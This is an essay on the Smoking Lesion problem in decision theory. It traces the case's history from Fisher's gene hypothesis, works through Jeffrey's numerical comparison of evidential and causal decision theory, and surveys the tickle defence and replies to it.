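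People can read Stalnaker's conditional in two ways, as Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Someone who took both boxes might say that if she had taken one, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be rich. She might also say that the closed box would still have been empty. On the first reading, a smoker could think, "If I quit, I would turn out to be the sort of person who lacks the gene." CDT needs the second reading, which holds fixed everything the choice does not influence. The philosopher Brian Skyrms distrusted this ambiguity and stated his own version of CDT in terms of factors outside the agent's influence.

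Skyrms also introduced a lesion into the literature in *Causal Necessity* (1980). He imagined that damage to the artery wall both hardens the arteries and leads people to consume more cholesterol, although the cholesterol does not cause the hardening. As in Fisher's hypothesis, a single cause produces both the behavior and the disease.

Other philosophers kept the smoker example and acknowledged its source. Eells and Sober (1986) list Fisher's pamphlet and Skyrms's book in the references of *Common Causes and Decision Theory*. In *Decision*, a chapter written in 1993 or later, Jeffrey cites the pamphlet and introduces the smoker's choice as a Newcomb problem that would have made sense to Fisher in the late 1950s. Jeffrey chose this example because he wanted a believable case, and Fisher had sincerely given the hypothesis some credence.

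The current name appears in Egan's 2005 draft of *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, an article published in 2007. Egan's case, "The Smoking Lesion", concerns Susan, who knows that smoking and lung cancer go together only because they have a common cause. She would rather smoke than not, whether or not she gets cancer, and Egan thought it clear that she should smoke. He calls the common cause "a condition" when he states the case, and a lesion only in the title and the later discussion. Ahmed tells nearly the same story about Susan in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), but makes the common cause a lesion from the start. The book's index lists Nozick, Stalnaker, Skyrms and Eells for the page where the case begins, but has no entry for Fisher.

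Egan may have coined the name or taken it from someone else. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, refers to "Andy Egan's Smoking Lesion", which suggests that Egan invented the case. But the same abstract lists it among supposed counterexamples to CDT, whereas Egan used it against EDT, so the abstract is not a careful record of the cases' origins. Egan himself called the example standard and representative of many in the literature. He recommended works on such cases by Gibbard and Harper, Eells, and Lewis, but not Skyrms's book, so the resemblance to the arterial lesion may be a coincidence.

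Replacing "gene" with "lesion" makes no difference to the choice. A person has her genes from conception and might acquire a lesion later, but the argument requires only that the condition is in place before she decides and that her decision cannot affect it. Later writers have treated the two as interchangeable. A definition on the forum LessWrong combines them as "a genetic lesion". The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* keeps the title "Smoking Lesion" but makes the common cause a gene variant, and Stern returns to the gene under the title "Big Tobacco's Dream". But the word "lesion" hides the connection with Fisher from readers new to the case.

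### Jeffrey's numbers

Jeffrey's version is fully numerical. His agent already smokes and must choose between continuing and quitting. She believes that a gene comes in a bad and a good form, or allele, and assigns a probability of 0.3 to having the bad one. The other probabilities depend on which allele she has.

| | Bad allele | Good allele |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing to smoke | 0.9 | 0.5 |
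| Probability of lung cancer | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The allele screens off smoking from cancer, but the agent does not know her allele, so her own behaviour tells her something about it. The probability that she has the bad allele, continues and gets cancer is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.054. The corresponding figure for the good allele is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0035. Dividing their sum by the total probability of continuing gives

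P(cancer | continue) = 0.0575 / 0.62 = 0.093.

The same steps for quitting give

P(cancer | quit) = 0.0095 / 0.38 = 0.025.

Comparing the acts under EDT also requires utilities. Jeffrey's results fit a scale on which continuing without cancer is worth 100, quitting without cancer 95, continuing with cancer 1 and quitting with cancer 0. Avoiding cancer therefore matters far more than the pleasure of smoking. The value of continuing is 100 − 99 × 0.093, or about 90.8, and the value of quitting is 95 − 95 × 0.025, or about 92.6. EDT therefore favours quitting by 1.8, the figure Jeffrey reports.

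If the agent knew her allele, her risk of cancer, b, would be the same whether she continued or quit. Continuing would then be better than quitting by 5 − 4b, which is 4.2 with the bad allele and 4.96 with the good one. So EDT recommends quitting while she doesn't know her allele, even though she knows it would recommend continuing whichever allele she found she had.

This happens because EDT weights the alleles differently for the two acts. Among people like her who continue, 43.5 per cent have the bad allele, compared with 7.9 per cent of those who quit. So most of the value of quitting comes from the good allele, though quitting does not change which allele she has. CDT uses her present probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, for both acts. Jeffrey did not publish the CDT totals, but they follow from his numbers and Skyrms's rule, the version of CDT he liked best.

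| | Value with the bad allele | Value with the good allele | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 80.20 | 99.01 | 90.82 | 93.37 |
| Quit | 76.00 | 94.05 | 92.63 | 88.64 |
| Advantage of continuing | +4.20 | +4.96 | −1.81 | +4.73 |

Whether EDT recommends quitting also depends on how uncertain the agent is about her allele. With the rest of the model unchanged, EDT recommends quitting only if her probability for the bad allele is between about 0.20 and 0.93. Outside that range, she is already so nearly sure of her allele that she learns little more from her behaviour, and the pleasure of smoking outweighs the bad news. CDT recommends continuing at any probability. Jeffrey also favoured continuing, though he came to doubt that the smoker had a real choice.

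### The smoker of 1958

Philosophers kept the common cause from Fisher's hypothesis but dropped his uncertainty. Fisher offered the genotype only as a possibility, while Susan *knows* that smoking is harmless. This makes the case a cleaner test of the two theories, because any advice to quit must rest on the evidence that smoking provides, not on a suspicion that it does harm.

They also needed the agent not to know her own condition. Stalnaker said so explicitly, and it matters because, in Jeffrey's figures, the two rules agree once the smoker learns which allele she has. Nobody could have tested for Fisher's gene in 1958 either, but research might have changed that. Jeffrey compared the gene to the "malaria vector," which scientists had a name for before 1898 but had not yet identified as the mosquito.

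The link between smoking and cancer is also weaker in Jeffrey's model than in the surveys. His probabilities imply a risk ratio of 3.7, which he did not calculate, whereas Cornfield and colleagues had to explain a ratio of about nine between smokers and non-smokers. Jeffrey compares continuing with quitting, and for that choice 3.7 is not far-fetched, since it lies between the ratios for heavier and lighter smokers in Hammond and Horn's data, 2.6 and 6.9. But his allele is only about 5.5 times as common among those who continue as among those who quit, and by the Cornfield condition a difference of that size could not account for a ratio of nine.

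Certainty matters more than the ratio. Suppose the agent follows CDT and, like Stalnaker's man, is unsure which explanation is right. If Fisher's hypothesis is true, continuing is better by 4.73. If smoking is what raises the risk from 2.5 to 9.3 per cent, continuing is worse by 1.81. Let q be her probability that smoking is the cause. She should be indifferent when

1.81q = 4.73(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.72. Above that she should quit. Stalnaker's man, with q at 0.5, should continue on these figures, by a margin of about 1.5.

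EDT favours quitting by 1.81 whatever the value of q, provided that both explanations imply the same conditional probabilities and the agent's act is not evidence for one explanation over the other. An agent who follows CDT needs an opinion about why smoking and cancer go together before she can decide, but one who follows EDT does not. If her confidence that smoking is the cause rises above 0.72, CDT also favours quitting.

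The threshold of 0.72 depends on invented utilities and risks, and a stronger effect of smoking would lower it. If smoking multiplied the 2.5 per cent risk by nine, continuing would be worse by about 15, and a follower of CDT should quit once her probability that smoking is the cause reached about a quarter. A smoker in 1958 who had read Fisher as well as Doll and Hill could easily have been that confident. Under CDT, she should quit as the insurance that Fisher thought perfectly rational, although Susan should smoke under the same theory.

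## Whether the case refutes evidential decision theory

Philosophers use Susan's case as an objection to EDT. They argue that someone who believes Fisher's hypothesis and enjoys smoking should smoke, but EDT implies that she should quit, so EDT is false. Hardly anyone disputes that she should smoke, and the statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, reports knowing of nobody who does. Most defenders of EDT instead deny that it implies she should quit.

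Nozick's 1969 article already contained the idea behind this reply. In his example, a man must choose between becoming an academic and becoming an athlete. He may have inherited a gene that causes a terrible disease in middle age and also inclines people towards academic life. Nozick admitted in a note that the example was not fully satisfactory. If the man prefers the academic life, his preference seems as strong a sign of the gene as the choice would be, so becoming an athlete anyway should not reassure him. A better example would need an inherited tendency to *decide* in a certain way, which the man could not detect from his preferences. Nozick was not sure that anyone could work out the details coherently.

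### The tickle defence

Eells built a full defence of EDT on this point in his 1982 book. In a passage quoted in Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), he assumed that a common cause can make a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking the best choice. He also assumed that she believes this and knows what her beliefs and desires are. Philosophers call the argument the tickle defence, after the urge, or "tickle", from which a smoker could infer that she probably has the gene.

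Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If the gene affects her choice only through T, then among people with the same T, carriers are no more likely to smoke than non-carriers:

P(smoke | T and gene) = P(smoke | T and no gene).

Independence works in both directions, so among people with the same T, smokers are no more likely than quitters to carry the gene. Since smoking does not itself cause cancer,

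P(cancer | T and smoke) = P(cancer | T).

T screens off smoking from cancer. Once an agent knows T, smoking gives her no further evidence that she will get cancer, so EDT permits her to smoke for pleasure.

An invented extension of Jeffrey's model shows how this works. It keeps his payoffs, his cancer risks and his probability for the bad allele, but assumes that the allele works through a craving. The craving affects 90 per cent of people with the bad allele and 30 per cent of the others. The smoking rate is 80 per cent among people with the craving and 20 per cent among those without it. So 74 per cent of people with the bad allele smoke (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), as do 38 per cent of the others.

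| What the agent knows about herself | Risk of cancer if she smokes | Risk of cancer if she quits | Advantage of smoking under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not whether she craves | 0.096 | 0.039 | −0.85 |
| That she craves | 0.117 | 0.117 | +4.53 |
| That she does not crave | 0.021 | 0.021 | +4.92 |

(The last row keeps Jeffrey's payoffs, though someone without a craving would probably enjoy smoking less.)

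Before she notices whether she has a craving, EDT favours quitting. Noticing a craving raises her estimated risk from 6.7 to 11.7 per cent, but the risk is then the same whether or not she quits.

In Eells's more general version of the tickle defense, the agent relies on a "metatickle", a true description of her own beliefs and desires, rather than a felt urge. A reflective agent might have a metatickle even when the gene produces no distinctive sensation. Eells at first assumed that the common cause screens off its two effects from each other, but he and Sober later defended EDT without that assumption.

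Some critics suspect that the defence tacitly relies on causal reasoning. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, points out that the craving lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so holding it fixed removes the misleading correlation, just as holding the gene fixed would. On this view, EDT gets the right answer by reproducing CDT's reasoning. Neal finds the defence "perhaps too clever" and doubts that it explains why people think Susan should smoke. He may be right about that, but EDT requires an agent to use all her evidence, and a craving she has noticed is part of that evidence whatever she thinks about causes.

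### Genes that bypass desire

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. The agent's desires would not fully reveal such a gene. Ahmed replied that the agent then chooses only whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the gene, so under EDT she should try. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts this reply in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, and it seems right for anything that interferes after the decision.

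A gene that influenced the decision itself, but not through desire, would be harder for EDT to deal with. EDT still recommends smoking if this influence is small. In the invented model, suppose that among people who crave cigarettes, 85 per cent of those with the bad allele smoke and 75 per cent of those with the good one do. For an agent with the craving, EDT then favours smoking by a margin of about 1.7. If the figures are 90 and 70 per cent, it favours quitting by about 1.3.

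Such a gene might influence which decision rule people follow. Eells thought a rational agent would dismiss this possibility because she would expect her training and the other causes of her rationality to overwhelm any effect of the gene on her decision rule. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation with cancer. EDT and CDT recommend the same choice for these people, so a difference in decision rules could not explain why those with the lesion smoke more.

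Neal answers Ahmed's and Eells's arguments with a story. Everyone once believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but did not cause it. There was in fact no correlation at the time. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer, and some smoked while others didn't. Later research found that a correlation had appeared. A randomised trial showed that smoking was harmless, and interviews found no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers. The only explanation left seems to be that a lesion causes cancer and also affects how people decide. Ahmed's argument does not apply, because everyone in the story has heard of the correlation. Eells's argument requires that nobody makes mistakes about decision theory, and Neal observes that many people have made such mistakes for decades.

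The agent in this story has no craving that would be evidence of the lesion before she chooses, so EDT seems to imply that she should abstain. Neal thinks she should smoke, for the same reason that Susan should. A defender of EDT could agree that she should abstain, on the grounds that smoking is evidence of the lesion here but not in Susan's case. This is consistent, but most people who think that Susan should smoke probably do not think it matters whether the lesion works through her desires or her reasoning.

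Neal also considers a test for the lesion. Under EDT, the agent should pay a small sum for the test and then smoke regardless of the result. In Jeffrey's original model, which includes no craving, quitting untested is worth 92.63 under EDT. Learning her allele and then continuing is worth 93.37, the value that CDT gives to continuing. Under EDT she should therefore pay up to 0.74 for the test, provided that taking it is not itself evidence about her allele. Neal calls such a payment clearly irrational. Ahmed had answered a similar objection about Newcomb's problem. He argued that the agent faces a different problem after the test, because her act is no longer a symptom of anything, and that assuming this makes no practical difference begs the question against EDT. He is right that the objection relies on a causal view of what matters, but it still seems odd to pay to escape evidence that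 one could simply ignore.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) reaches a result that helps Eells. He writes the smoking lesion as a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes. For a follower of EDT or CDT, the decision rule and her model of the world fully determine what she does. If the lesion affects neither the rule nor the model, it can cause smoking only in people who follow neither theory. An agent who knows that she follows EDT would then have little reason to apply the population's statistics to herself. But Sjölander's equations can also allow the lesion to affect the decision rule, in which case Neal's problem returns.

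### Agents who do not know their desires

Schwarz is more worried by the assumption that the agent knows her own desires. Decision theory requires her to choose the act with the highest expected utility, given her actual beliefs and desires. She could do this reliably without knowing what they are, and according to many psychological theories, people often act on desires they don't know they have.

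Lewis had made a similar objection in 1981. He granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that decision theory should also advise a partly rational agent, who "cannot quite tell the strengths of his beliefs and desires". Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since it requires an opinion about every relevant causal relationship, and that the two theories should be compared at their best. This is a fair way to compare ideals, but it does less to answer a counterexample, because CDT gives Susan good advice even if she is unsure how much she wants a cigarette.

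Ahmed suggested that deliberation would supply the missing self-knowledge, because the agent learns that she has the desire as she becomes confident that she will smoke. Schwarz objects that this comes too late. While she is only leaning towards smoking, the news that she will smoke is still bad. Once she is certain, she has already decided, and EDT can no longer assign a value to quitting, because it would need probabilities conditional on her quitting, to which she now gives probability zero.

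Ahmed has another argument, which does not require the agent to know how strong her desires are. Suppose that EDT recommends abstaining, that she knows smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains, this will be her reason. Abstaining would then show only that she responds to bad news, as followers of EDT do. It would give her no evidence about whether she has the gene, so smoking would not be worse news, which contradicts the assumption that it is.

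Schwarz answers with a more detailed case, "Smoking Lesion 2". The gene causes cancer and also a desire so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Other people have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene but does not know it. She slightly prefers smoking and strongly prefers to avoid cancer. Carriers who follow EDT will smoke, so if she abstains, she can be confident that she is not a carrier. EDT therefore tells her to abstain, while CDT tells her to smoke. Ahmed's argument fails because she does not know that smoking is worse news by her own standards. If she were a carrier, it would not be.

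The case requires the agent to have strikingly little self-knowledge. If she could tell whether she would accept getting cancer in order to smoke, she would know whether she had the gene. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent. But he argues that it need not be realistic to pose a problem for EDT, as long as it is coherent and EDT's recommendation in it is clearly bad.

### Jeffrey's denial that the smoker has a choice

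Jeffrey eventually gave a different reply. He argued that a smoker who accepts Fisher's hypothesis believes her genotype has already fixed her odds of continuing to smoke, at nine to one with the bad allele and one to one with the good one. She does not know which odds are hers, and deliberating cannot change them, so she is trying to discover how her mind is already made up. EDT may still rank quitting above continuing as news, but this ranking is not advice, because "there is no decision left for you to make".

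He also thought that Newcomb problems specify too much. The probabilities of states given acts and of acts given states together fix how likely the agent is to perform each act. In ordinary decision problems, that probability can change as she deliberates.

Jeffrey thought that people who had repeatedly "quit" would recognise the smoker's predicament, and addiction does make his description more believable. But he also wrote that a smoker who accepted Fisher's hypothesis would be foolish to quit, or even to try, which is hard to understand if she has no choice. He conceded that people may also be finding out what they are already committed to when they deliberate in ordinary situations, which would mean that the smoker is not a special case.

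A high probability of smoking among people with a certain genotype also does not show that they make no choice about it. Some of the identical twins Fisher studied had different smoking habits. If 90 per cent of carriers smoke, that figure may summarise many separate decisions. Jeffrey supposed that the genes would affect smoking by changing how much importance people place on pleasure, inconvenience and social pressure, which people weigh when they choose.

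### Whether the defence extends to Newcomb's problem

Eells thought the same reasoning should lead a follower of EDT to take both boxes. Ahmed uses the tickle defence for medical cases but recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The two positions are compatible because the problems differ in what the agent can learn about herself. A craving distinguishes some smokers from others, but in Newcomb's problem everyone wants money and has the same beliefs about the boxes. Neal concludes that people must choose differently because they follow different decision rules or apply them with different skill. He finds it odd that Ahmed allows a common cause to affect how people deliberate in the prisoner's dilemma, where two people each decide whether to cooperate, but not in the smoking lesion.

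Eells hoped that deliberation would give the agent the self-knowledge she needs. Skyrms modelled the process and found that it can stall. An agent who follows EDT leans towards taking one box because that is better news. As she becomes surer that she will take it, she learns less about the contents from her choice, and taking both starts to look as good. Her deliberation stops when the two acts are equally attractive. At that point she is almost sure of taking one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up taking both only if she starts out nearly certain that she will.

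Huttegger replies that she has no reason to stop there. As long as her act provides evidence about the box, she has more to learn about herself. If she continues until it provides none, she will take both boxes. He limits this result to agents who believe that their beliefs, desires and decision rule alone determine what they do. Someone who thinks the predictor understands her decisions better than she does may still take one box. Khan shows that the method does not reconcile EDT and CDT in every problem. In Death in Damascus, where each option looks worse once the agent leans towards it, the method needs further, questionable assumptions.

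Sjölander's comparison helps explain why someone might smoke but take only one box. He asks which decision theory a policymaker should want everyone to follow. In the smoking lesion, making everyone follow EDT would not remove any lesions, and CDT does at least as well if people's beliefs are accurate. In Newcomb's problem, changing people's decision theory might change what the predictor puts in the box. With the usual sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT does better if it lowers the probability of a two-box prediction by more than 0.001. This supports a policy of taking one box, but followers of CDT can accept that policy and still say that an agent should take both boxes once they are filled. Functional decision theory, a rival to both, also recommends smoking because, according to Academian, in *Smoking Lesion*, the agent's decision procedure does not influence whether she gets cancer.

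### Whether the smoking story distorts the verdict

Readers must suppose that smoking is harmless when they think about Susan's choice, though they know this is false. Another version of the wiki entry, *Smoking Lesion*, calls the presentation needlessly confusing and suggests using toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, instead. Other writers use chewing gum. In the philosopher Huw Price's version, which *Egan and Agents* discusses, the state that precedes a migraine makes people eat chocolate, but the chocolate does not cause the migraine. *Egan and Agents* holds that an intelligent person with no training in decision theory would clearly say that a chocolate lover with migraines should eat the chocolate.

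What readers know about tobacco should, if anything, make them want Susan to quit. Nearly all of them think she should smoke, so the false premise is unlikely to have produced that verdict. The story may distort the debate in another way, because everyone knows that smokers crave cigarettes and readers naturally assume that the gene works through a craving that Susan would notice. This makes the tickle defence easy to accept. Replacing cigarettes with chocolate does not help, because people crave chocolate too. Neal's lesion is a harder test of EDT because it produces no craving, but people are probably also less sure what someone with that lesion should do.
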